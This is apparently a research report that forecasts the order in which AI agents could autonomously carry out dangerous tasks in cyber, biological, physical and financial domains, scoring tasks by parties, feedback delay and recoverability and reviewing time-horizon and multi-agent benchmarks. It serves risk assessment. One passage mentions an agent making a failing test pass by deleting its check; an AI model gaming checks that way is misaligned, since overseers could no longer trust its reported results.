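# Which dangerous tasks AI agents will manage early or late: coordination and delayed feedback as limits on autonomous capability

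## What does it mean for coordination, not knowledge, to limit a dangerous task?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Agents already write software, look for weaknesses in computer systems and carry out parts of scientific research. AI companies and governments therefore want to know which dangerous kinds of work agents will manage without human direction, and in what order. Four domains where such work could do great damage are cyberattack, biological weapons, physical operations and finance. One way to predict the order is to look at the structure of the work rather than its subject.

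Autonomous capability is the ability to carry a task from goal to result without a person directing or repairing the work. If agents fail mainly on tasks that involve several parties, where the effects of each step carry over to later ones and feedback is late or rare, then domains made up of such tasks should see autonomous capability later than domains where one actor can try a task, check the result and try again. The premise is an empirical claim about how agents fail, and a reader can doubt it while accepting the inference.

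The premise has at least a plausible reason behind it. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so requires a way to tell success from failure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this kind of training with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The article also reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That trial concerns judgement, though, and poor judgement in a lone agent is a different problem from an inability to get twenty people to act together.

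### An equation and a wedding

A task is knowledge-limited if the actor would succeed once it had the missing facts or skill. For example, an agent might be unable to solve a hard equation until someone gives it a substitution that turns the equation into a familiar form. The rest is routine, and the agent can check its answer within seconds by putting it back into the equation.

Now suppose the agent has to arrange a wedding with twenty suppliers, and it has every price list, every contract, and the best checklist an experienced planner could write. The wedding can still go wrong because each supplier is a party, meaning a person, firm or separate agent with its own information and aims, whose action the task depends on. The florist may have taken a better-paid job for the same afternoon and not mentioned it. Even if each supplier had a 98% chance of doing what it agreed to do, independently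 of the others, all twenty would do so only about two times in three, so a good planner has to notice problems and fix them.

The same example illustrates the other terms that matter for the forecast. Persistent state means the conditions left by earlier actions that limit or change what can be done later. For example, the deposit on the venue fixes the date, which rules out some caterers. Persistent state is a feature of the world, not of the agent's memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, adds that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once and the information a system keeps between steps can vary independently. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the first informative sign of whether it worked. For a caterer booked in January, it may last until the guests sit down in August. Feedback density is how often and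 how specifically the actor learns how well the task is going. It is low if a supplier just reports "all fine" every few weeks. Recoverability is how easily the actor can undo or repeat a failed attempt, and it is low for a wedding.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as a planner's ability to notice hesitation in a caterer's voice. Documents cannot transfer it, so a tester who provides only documents may mistake a lack of tacit knowledge for a coordination problem.

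### Telling the two limits apart

The basic test is whether the actor succeeds once given the missing facts. If so, knowledge was the limit. When coordination is the limit, the actor still tends to fail because it has to manage parties, timing and earlier choices together.

The test must be careful about which facts it supplies, because some are known only to the other parties, and getting them is part of the work. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that spread the relevant facts across several agents running GPT-4.1, now an old model, and let them talk. Accuracy peaked at 23% after fifteen rounds of discussion, 50 percentage points lower than when every agent had all the facts from the start. Directly instructing the agents to share all information raised it only to 47%. Coordination was the limit here,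 even though supplying all the facts helped, because the group already had the knowledge and its members failed to choose the messages that would bring it out. A fair test therefore supplies what an actor could have learned without the other parties' help, and counts getting the rest as coordination. It also cannot supply facts that do not exist yet, such as whether the band will cancel in June.

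An agent that fails despite having all the facts has not necessarily hit a coordination limit either. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in a simple game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. It compares the option a model's own written calculation favours with the option the model picks. The two can differ even though no second party is involved. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) looks for the same gap in long-running inventory decisions, where an agent may fail to recognise that demand has shifted, or may state the right diagnosis and then place the wrong order. To measure the second error, the benchmark compares the agent with an ideal decision-maker that sees only what the agent sees. Comparing it with an all-knowing one would mix errors caused by missing information with failures to act on what the agent knew.

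The second half of the test keeps the facts, removes the other parties, and checks whether the agent succeeds alone. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025) contains a harmless version of both halves. In its default setting, an agent solves a telecoms customer's problem while a simulated customer also controls part of the system. One variant gives the agent the full sequence of actions for both sides, which removes most of the reasoning but leaves the collaboration. Another removes the customer and lets the agent act alone. *$\tau^2$-Bench* reports that working with an active user who shares control was still a significant challenge for the models of mid-2025. For two models, adding a document that described the proper workflow lowered success even when they already had the plan, so giving an agent more text evidently doesn't always give it more knowledge.

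*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) applies the idea to programming by comparing one agent that holds two requirements with two agents that hold one each. In another condition, the two agents can exchange messages, and each also receives its partner's requirement word for word. If this pair still did worse than the single agent, missing information about the partner's requirement could not explain the whole gap.

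The failures that remain after both halves of the test may come from plain difficulty in reasoning. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), which divides data among as many as 100 agents, the agents formatted messages and answered their peers competently. In 37% of failures, however, an agent submitted an answer before it had gathered enough information; one had contacted only 28 of 100 peers. *Silo-Bench* attributes the bottleneck to reasoning about how to combine the pieces. This is a fair objection to using the word "coordination" loosely, although deciding when one has heard from enough peers is hardly separate from coordinating with them. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperating coding agents, defines coordination more broadly, including keeping one's promises and predicting what a partner will do.

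What limits a task can also differ from one model to another. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative bomb-defusal puzzle, communication accounted for about 60% of losses across seven models and reasoning for about 25%. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, reasoning accounted for 60%. That model usually set up an efficient way to communicate but then worked out the wrong answer. These shares are approximate because language models classified the losses. "Coordination-limited" therefore describes a task together with the actors who attempt it, and a better model can change what limits the task.

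### Acting alone, helping a person, and doing harm

Autonomous capability differs from assisted capability, which is what a person can do with an AI's help that the person could not do alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives a usable measure of the harmful kind: the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model, relative to public documents, search engines and ordinary software. The baseline matters because a model that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the same relation schematically as

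$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X),$$

where the terms in brackets are the user's unaided capability, the AI's capability and whatever outside access the pair has. Nobody has calibrated the function, and it need not rise with every kind of help.

A range of arrangements lies between the two. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, from a system that only answers prompts, through one that carries out plans with human checkpoints, to one that can acquire resources or start further agents. Its fourth level, long operation with delegated authority, comes closest to autonomous work in the forecast's sense. But an agent's permissions are poor evidence of its competence, because a company can delegate authority to an agent that then fails.

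A coordination limit constrains an AI agent acting alone more than a person using AI as an adviser, because the person can make the calls, wait for deliveries and keep the relationships going. If that person lacked only knowledge, AI assistance could make a coordination-limited task dangerous long before any agent could do it alone. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, treats this as a central danger with chemical and biological weapons, because an AI that could replace an expert adviser would enable more people to attempt them. The forecast covers only autonomous capability, so a task's late place in it is no assurance that dangerous assisted use will also come late.

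How often harm occurs depends on motive, defences and law as well as capability. Karnofsky observes that few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer of them want to. Controls on key materials could limit the risk even if an AI gave good advice. Early cases of AI-enabled fraud might push banks to spend more on detection before losses grew very large.

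*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates harm from capability by dividing estimated total risk with AI by estimated risk without it. With the AI of late 2025, the largest proportional rise came in a phishing scenario, and the rise had no clear link to the attacker's existing capability. These figures are estimates from experts and simulated experts, not counts of attacks. They still show why the capabilities that improve most may not add the most expected damage, because a modest gain in something many people attempt may matter more than a large gain in something almost nobody tries.

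### Why the slowest part sets the pace

A threat domain includes many different tasks. Within cyberattack, for instance, Karnofsky separates finding and exploiting software flaws, which arguably suits language models, from the broader ability to run operations at the level of the leading intelligence services. On his account, a damaging attack requires much more than a flaw and a program that exploits it. Agents' success on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, is therefore evidence about some of these tasks but not necessarily about the rest.

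An end-to-end result needs all its necessary parts. The chance that all of them succeed can never exceed the chance of the weakest. If nine parts each succeed 95% of the time and a tenth succeeds 10% of the time, independently, the whole succeeds about 6% of the time. Perfecting the first nine would raise that only to 10%. The same holds for arrival. Let $T_i$ be the point at which agents become reliable at part $i$. Then

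$$T_{\text{harm}} = \min_{\text{routes}} \; \max_{i \text{ in route}} T_i.$$

Agents can complete a route to a harm only once they can do every necessary part, including joining the parts together. The harm becomes possible as soon as they can complete any one route. A part that agents learn to do late therefore delays the harm only if every route requires it. An agent that hires someone to do that part is using a new route, which adds hiring and supervision as parts.

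A single domain, such as cyber, can therefore include both harms that AI agents could cause early and harms they could cause only later. Copying data from one badly defended network may involve only steps that give quick feedback. Disrupting services across a region may also require months of undetected access and several actions at the right moment.

An agent can make up for being weak at one part of a task by retrying it, provided it can easily recover from failures and recognise a success. Twenty independent attempts with a 10% chance each give an 88% chance of at least one success, but real attempts are less independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on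 the rest, which are the only tasks where repetition helps.

A manager, human or AI, might be able to avoid the slow parts of a large project by cutting it into small, well-defined pieces. Cotra (2026) considers this for software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project precisely enough for workers with no view of the whole to carry it out might take two months. The approach might still work surprisingly well for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more tracking and documentation than human teams. Dividing the work then becomes a necessary part of the project, and AI may become able to do it earlier or later than the other parts.

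### Task length, and the meaning of early and late

The best-known yardstick for agents measures length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes. In its simplest form the curve is

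$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time a task takes, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $h$ is the horizon, since $P(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor do a thousand separate one-hour problems make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them.

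Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

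The more serious gap for the forecast is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR points out that most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. A lengthening horizon on such tasks is therefore good evidence about long work for one actor, but much weaker evidence about work that requires coordination, such as the wedding.

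Time horizons also show the risk of attaching dates to forecasts. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

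"Early" and "late" describe an order of arrival. Calling one harm earlier than another means predicting that, as models improve, agents will become able to bring it about from start to finish first. The gap could be a few months or many years. The forecast would be wrong, whatever the year, if agents came to manage slow, many-party operations while still failing at comparable work that one actor could check and repeat.

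## How can tasks be classified by their structure?

To check the forecast, researchers need to decide which tasks are slow and involve many parties before they see how agents perform on them. Otherwise, they could call a task coordination-limited just because agents had failed at it. In *Coordination*, Rice, Zackrison and Seibold say that organisation researchers commonly make a similar mistake when they judge how well a group coordinates by whether it delivered the product. Researchers in organisation studies, AI and psychology have classified tasks for different purposes, but none of their schemes covers everything the forecast needs.

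### How one person's work depends on another's

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson sought to explain why organisations group their staff as they do, and distinguished three ways in which people's work can depend on other people's. Rice and colleagues list them from the simplest to the most complex. Under pooled interdependence, each person contributes to the whole but nobody relies directly on anyone else's contribution, as when ten proofreaders each check one chapter of a book. Under sequential interdependence, one person has to act before another can. The printer, for example, waits for the corrected text. Under reciprocal interdependence, people rely on each other back and forth, like an author who rewrites a chapter in reply to an editor, whose next comments depend on the rewrite. In 1976 Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig added team interdependence, where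 people work jointly and at the same time, as a sports team does.

*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists practical conclusions that Thompson drew from these types. To limit the effort of coordination, an organisation first groups reciprocally dependent jobs, then sequentially dependent ones, and uses standard rules where neither kind of dependence exists. The type of dependence also affects how an organisation judges its units when it cannot fully trace causes and effects. It can check whether a unit followed the rules or filled its quota on schedule. But when units coordinate by adjusting to each other, Thompson proposed that the organisation judges each one by how much confidence the others express in it. If that is right, tasks whose parties depend closely on each other will often have vague feedback too, and it will be hard to tell whether the dependence or the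 feedback makes an agent fail.

Thompson's types leave out the size of a task. *Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) gives a more general model, which describes any task by its products, the acts that produce them and the information cues that guide those acts. Component complexity grows with the number of different acts and cues. Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts must fit together in order and timing, and dynamic complexity depends on how much those relationships change during the work. A tax return with two hundred boxes has high component complexity, but a person can fill in most of the boxes in any order. A dinner of five hot dishes may involve fewer acts, but the cook must finish all the dishes at the same time. If the guests keep changing their arrival time, the dinner also becomes dynamically complex. METR's time horizon cannot distinguish these cases, because any of the three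 kinds of complexity can make a task long.

### What kind of world the agent faces

Computer scientists have usually classified the agent's environment rather than its task. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), described several kinds of environment to help students design agents, and later editions list seven properties. An environment can be fully or partly observable, contain one agent or several, and be discrete, like a chessboard, or continuous, like a road. It is deterministic if the current state and the agent's action fully determine what happens next. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County explain two more distinctions. In an episodic environment, earlier actions do not affect later episodes, while in a sequential one they do. A dynamic environment, unlike a static one, can change while the agent is thinking.

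The seventh property is whether the agent knows the rules of its environment. This is the closest the scheme comes to a knowledge limit, and it differs from whether the agent can see everything in the environment. Alex, who publishes study notes on the textbook, gives the example of solitaire, where a player may know every rule and still be unable to see the face-down cards.

These properties distinguish games well, but real-world tasks less well. *Environment types*, a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, compares chess with taxi driving. Chess without a clock is fully observable, static and discrete. Taxi driving has none of these properties, and the slide gives the real world in general the same labels as taxi driving. Driving a taxi and running a restaurant would therefore be classified alike, even though a driver learns within a second whether the brakes worked and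 a restaurant owner may wait a year to learn whether the location is good.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, who studied when people can trust their intuition, focused on feedback instead. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the education blog Learning Spy, summarises the distinction between kind environments, which give accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones, where feedback is absent or biased. Weather forecasting is kind because a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether the prediction was right. Hiring is more wicked because a manager sees how the new staff turn out but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Feedback can therefore be frequent and detailed but still misleading.

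People can sometimes change how kind an environment is. Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) applies Hogarth's idea to engineering and argues that engineers must build kind systems. An agent might do something similar by writing its own tests before it starts work, so a task's structure is not always fixed in advance.

### METR's messiness score

METR drew up its own list of 16 task features, called "messiness" factors, because its test tasks are tidier than most real work. The list appears in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it, from 0 to 16. Two contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks. METR presents the factors as a single list, and this report added the groups shown in the table.

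| Concern | Factor | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Other actors and change | Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
| | Suboptimal behaviour exploited | A competitor takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with other agents or services in real time, or manage several processes in parallel |
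| Limited second chances | Resource limited | Success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| | Not easily resettable | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanently costly mistake in the first half of the work |
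| Feedback and judgement | Difficult counterfactuals | The agent struggles to tell whether its own action or something else caused an effect |
| | No provided verification | The agent has no ready way to check its answer or score partway through |
| | Not purely automatic scoring | A computer cannot do all of the scoring |
| | Non-explicit scoring | Missing information about the scoring leaves the best course of action uncertain |
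| | Implicit generalisability | An answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account |
| Information and realism | Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not be expected to know beforehand |
| | Novel situation | An unusual feature makes the task significantly harder |
| | Real-life source | The task represents or comes from a real problem, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part |
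| Changes to the agent | Self-modification | The agent must alter part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement | The agent must permanently improve its own performance on a wide range of tasks |

Some of these definitions are stricter than their names suggest. The "fairly weak practitioner", for instance, is at the 20th percentile of people with the right background but no experience of the particular task. Training a small language model to a stated accuracy would count under implicit generalisability if the scorers also cared whether the model was fast enough to use.

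Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the messiness factors partly because they expected these to be hard for the models of the time. That may exaggerate any link between messiness and failure, and the list may apply less well to much older or newer models.

The list also has two limitations for this report. No factor measures how long the agent must wait for feedback, so a task whose result arrives in a year could have the same score as one whose result arrives in a minute. The "real-time coordination" factor also covers both working with other agents and running several computer processes at once, although dealing with a supplier who might take a better offer is a different problem from dealing with a program that might crash.

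### Which tasks AI could learn through practice

Tasks can also be classified by how easily someone could build a place for an agent to practise them, since developers improve agents by rewarding successful attempts. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores 17,951 tasks across 894 US occupations on this basis. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each task according to written instructions. Its prompt also included the name of the occupation, because drafting a letter may be routine for a legal secretary but delicate for a chief executive.

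The model first applied a physical gate. A task that requires a body scores zero, regardless of its other features, because the index covers only software training environments. Of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores, 43.9% failed the gate. The model then rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, with 10 always the most favourable to training.

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 |
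|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the result, and they disagree | A program can check it with certainty |
| Simulability | Practice needs live markets or real people with something at stake | The setting is digital and trivially cheap to copy |
| Observability | Critical information is tacit or bodily | All the information is available digitally |
| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure |
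| Sequential depth | Dozens of decisions depend on earlier ones | One input leads to one output |
| Feedback | Signals are rare, late and general | Signals are immediate and diagnose each step |
| Tool access | The work needs complex software that a program cannot control | The work consists of text, code or commands |
| Output | Quality lies in a continuing process or relationship | The result is a self-contained object that someone can grade |

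For a task $i$ that passes the gate, the index is

$$RL_i = \frac{\bar{S}_i - 1}{9} \times 100,$$

where $\bar{S}_i$ is the plain average of the eight scores. A task with all ones gets 0, a task with all tens gets 100, and an average of 5.5 gives 50. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones, though the weighting makes almost no difference.

Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest group score, at 56.1, followed by office and administrative work at 53.2. Construction has the lowest, at 7.6. Data entry is the highest-scoring single occupation, at 76.1, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero because all their tasks fail the gate.

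The more surprising results come from a comparison with an older index by Eloundou and colleagues, which estimates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Power plant operators and railway conductors rank low on the older index but high on this one, because they choose among a limited set of actions and their instruments respond at once. Microbiologists and chief executives rank high on the older index but low on this one, for different reasons. Much of a microbiologist's work fails the physical gate. A chief executive works mostly in words, but people disagree about what counts as success and nobody can easily simulate a company. A low score alone doesn't show which reason applies, and the difference matters a great deal for biological weapons.

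The index measures learnability, or how feasible it would be to train a model on a task, not whether current models can do it, so a high score for power plant operators is no evidence that an agent could run a power plant today. The scoring instructions also allow for methods that might plausibly arrive within five years, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that someone still has to decide that each training environment is worth the cost of building. Learnability differs from present usefulness, although the new index and the main version of the older one correlate at 0.912 across all occupations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation drops to 0.379 when both indices leave out the tasks that fail the gate, so much of the apparent agreement comes from both giving physical work low scores.

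Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, ranked occupations almost identically to Gemini, with correlations of at least 0.96 between every pair of models. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, averaging 33.1 per occupation against Gemini's 29.0. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate than agreement between people who have done the jobs, since the models may share misconceptions. Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest checking the index against actual automation as a next step.

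Some rankings look odd. Mental health counsellors rank above the median, even though the paper uses the outcome of psychotherapy as its example of something that professionals dispute. This is probably because the median is low, since so many tasks score zero at the gate. Counsellors score only about five to seven points above the median.

A plain average can also hide a disqualifying weakness. The paper calls simulability a prerequisite, without which this kind of training is impractical. But a task with a 1 for simulability and a 10 for the other seven criteria would still score 87.5, well above data entry.

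The eight dimensions also overlap heavily, as a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores. These properties may really go together in working life, or the language model, which rated all eight dimensions at once, may have based its scores on a single overall assessment of each task.

### Five attributes for comparing tasks

The schemes have much in common despite their different origins. Several treat other actors as a source of difficulty, including Thompson's types, the textbook's distinction between one agent and several, and METR's factors for coordination and competition. Dependence between earlier and later steps appears in Wood's coordinative complexity, the textbook's sequential environments and the index's sequential depth. Hogarth's scheme is based entirely on feedback, which is also a large part of both recent schemes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang,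 2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, similarly sorts tasks by how new their decisions are and how well a computer can check the result. Routine bug fixes are at one extreme and product strategy is at the other.

Only METR's list deals directly with whether an actor can undo a mistake, and only Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index explicitly covers the wait for feedback. The index combines this wait with how frequent and specific the feedback is, but these can vary separately. For example, a builder may get detailed inspection reports every day and still wait years to learn whether the foundations hold.

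Five attributes cover this common ground and fill the two gaps. A task scores 0, 1 or 2 on each, and a higher score always means a harder structure, unlike in the training index. A task with dense feedback therefore scores 0 for feedback density.

| Attribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Nobody else needs to act | Others do defined jobs, separately or in turn | The actor and others must keep adjusting to each other |
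| Persistent state | Earlier actions do not limit later ones | They set limits that the actor can remove | They bind much of the remaining work |
| Feedback delay | Up to an hour | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Feedback density | Most steps bring a specific sign of success or failure | Signs are occasional or vague | The actor learns little before the end |
| Recoverability | A retry costs almost nothing | A retry costs noticeable time or money | The actor cannot retry, or could not afford to |

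The total ranges from 0 to 10. The delay score is based on the slowest feedback on any step the result depends on. To account for Hogarth's point about bias, a signal counts as feedback only if it tracks real success.

The total excludes knowledge demand and bodily work, which are each rated separately as low, medium or high. It excludes knowledge demand because the aim is to find out whether structure matters apart from knowledge. It excludes bodily work because that stops a software agent for a different reason, and because the agent may be able to hire someone to do it, which reduces the bodily work but adds a party. Liang also treats physical action as a separate limit but groups it with waiting, since clinical trials would still take years even if an AI designed a perfect drug in seconds. Here the years of waiting count as feedback delay, and only the laboratory and hospital work counts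 as bodily.

The five-part score is new to this report, and nobody has validated it. The cut-off points are rough, and there is no evidence that the five attributes deserve equal weight. Like the training index, the score is a sum, so two tasks with the same total can be hard for quite different reasons. The separate scores therefore matter more than the total. A proper validation would have several people score the same tasks without knowing how agents had done on them, check whether the scorers agreed, and only then compare the scores with the agents' results.

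### A software test and a restaurant

Suppose a change to a program has caused one automated test to fail, and an agent has to repair the program without breaking anything else. Nobody else needs to act, so the task scores 0 for parties. The agent can restore the old files at any time, so persistent state and recoverability also score 0. Running the test takes seconds and usually shows which line failed, so feedback delay and density score 0 too. The total is 0, even though the knowledge demand could be high if the fault lies in obscure numerical code. The task requires no physical work.

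Small changes to the task would raise its score. If the faulty code belonged to another team that had to approve the repair, the task would score 1 for parties. If the test failed only about once every few days, the agent would have to wait that long to find out whether a repair had worked, and the task would score 1 for delay. The agent could also make the test pass by deleting the check inside it. The test would then no longer track success, so it would not count as feedback under the scoring rule.

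Opening a restaurant that covers its costs within a year is close to the other extreme. Parties scores 2 because the landlord, builders, inspectors, suppliers and staff all have to act, and their plans affect each other. For example, the chef may want a larger oven that needs better ventilation, but the landlord may refuse to let the builders cut through the roof. Persistent state scores 2 because the lease fixes the location, the rent and the size of the kitchen before the first customer arrives. Feedback delay also scores 2, since the owner will not know for months whether the location was right. Density scores 1 because inspections and daily takings provide regular feedback, but a quiet week could be due to the food, the prices or the weather. Recoverability scores 2 because most owners cannot afford a second attempt, which brings the total to 9. The knowledge demand is medium, since much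 of what a new owner needs to know about food safety or accounts is in books. The task also involves a great deal of bodily work.

Parts of the project have much easier structures. An agent could draft the menu or compare suppliers' prices in an afternoon and easily redo either. An owner can also make some of the harder parts easier, for instance by serving the planned menu for one night in a borrowed kitchen. The owner would see guests' reactions within hours, and a bad evening would do little harm. But the trial would reveal almost nothing about how many people will walk past the real restaurant on a rainy winter weekday.

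## Why would late feedback and many parties make a task hard for an AI agent?

If a restaurant closes after a year, any of its owner's hundreds of decisions might have contributed, such as agreeing to a high rent or choosing a menu that didn't suit the street. Working out which earlier action caused a later result is called credit assignment. It gets harder as more actions come between a decision and its result, and harder still when other people's actions affect the result.

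### Learning from a single result

Minsky's *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) described the problem of late feedback for programs that play games. A chess program gets a result at the end of the game, but a win does not show which moves were good. If the program repeats the moves from games it won, it will also repeat blunders that its opponents failed to punish. Over many games the blunders should turn up more often in losses, so the program can tell them apart from the good moves. But it needs far more games than it would if someone graded each move.

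A program that has never won has even less to learn from. Minsky warned that searching through a large space of possible attempts is usually enormously inefficient. Suppose a machine has ten controls with ten settings each, and a light that comes on only when all ten controls are right. Researchers call this kind of signal a sparse reward. An agent that tries settings at random needs ten billion attempts on average, which would take about 317 years at one attempt per second. The light stays off even when nine controls are right, so the agent can't tell a near miss from any other failure. If each control had its own light, the agent would need at most a hundred attempts.

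The usual reply is that today's agents don't start at random. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including instructions for many kinds of work. An agent trained on the manuals of similar machines might choose each setting correctly 90% of the time. It would then turn on the light in about one attempt in three, giving reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reward. This reply is strong for tasks that people have described in detail, but weaker where the right choice depends on tacit knowledge or on something nobody has written down, such as which caterer is about to go out of business.

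Minsky also discussed remedies that don't depend on prior knowledge. A trainer can reward partial goals, or start with easy problems and make them gradually harder. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had another method, which meant it could learn from every move instead of waiting for the end of the game. It used a formula to estimate how good a position was. At each move, it compared this estimate with a second one, obtained by working through possible continuations, and used the difference to correct the formula.

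Samuel's program could look ahead because the rules of draughts determine which positions can follow. An agent with a good internal model of its surroundings can similarly predict a plan's results and reject a bad plan without trying it. For a restaurant, the agent would have to predict how passers-by will respond to a menu over a year. It could fully test that prediction only by waiting a year, so late feedback also slows improvements to the internal model.

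### Catching errors in time

Feedback matters during an attempt as well as between attempts. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

Now suppose the agent notices 90% of its errors at once and repairs them. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing the task becomes

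$$0.995^{32} \approx 0.85.$$

The agent now succeeds more than four times as often, though it is no better at getting a step right the first time. Even if it caught only half of its errors, it would succeed 44% of the time.

If an error only shows up after the last step, the agent cannot make these repairs along the way. It may still be able to make them afterwards, but they can be much harder because the effects of the error persist. For example, correcting a wrong kitchen measurement might take one phone call on the day it was taken, but three months later it might mean replacing the cupboards. An agent can also check its own work before the result arrives, which helps it catch arithmetic mistakes but not a false belief about what customers want.

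Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar arithmetic to METR's time-horizon data. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. Minutes here are the time a human would need. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

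where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. If the model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord presented this as suggestive, and both curves are weak evidence about work that involves other parties.

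In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible model, in which the hazard can change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises during the task if $k$ is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. This makes a large difference for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. With a one-hour horizon and a $k$ of 0.6, an agent would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard, but only 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 93%.

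A falling hazard would weaken the argument about accumulating errors, because an agent that survives the early part of a task would be less likely to fail later. However, the curve could have the same shape even if no task became safer as it went on. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After thirty minutes, the agent has already failed at nearly all the riskier tasks, so the average risk among those still running is only about 1.5%. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot rule out a constant hazard, or even a rising one, when $k$ appears to be below 1.

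Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these models, that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work on its own. The test task was a chain of simple calculations, each of which used the previous answer. In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao lengthened its task from 48 steps to 96.

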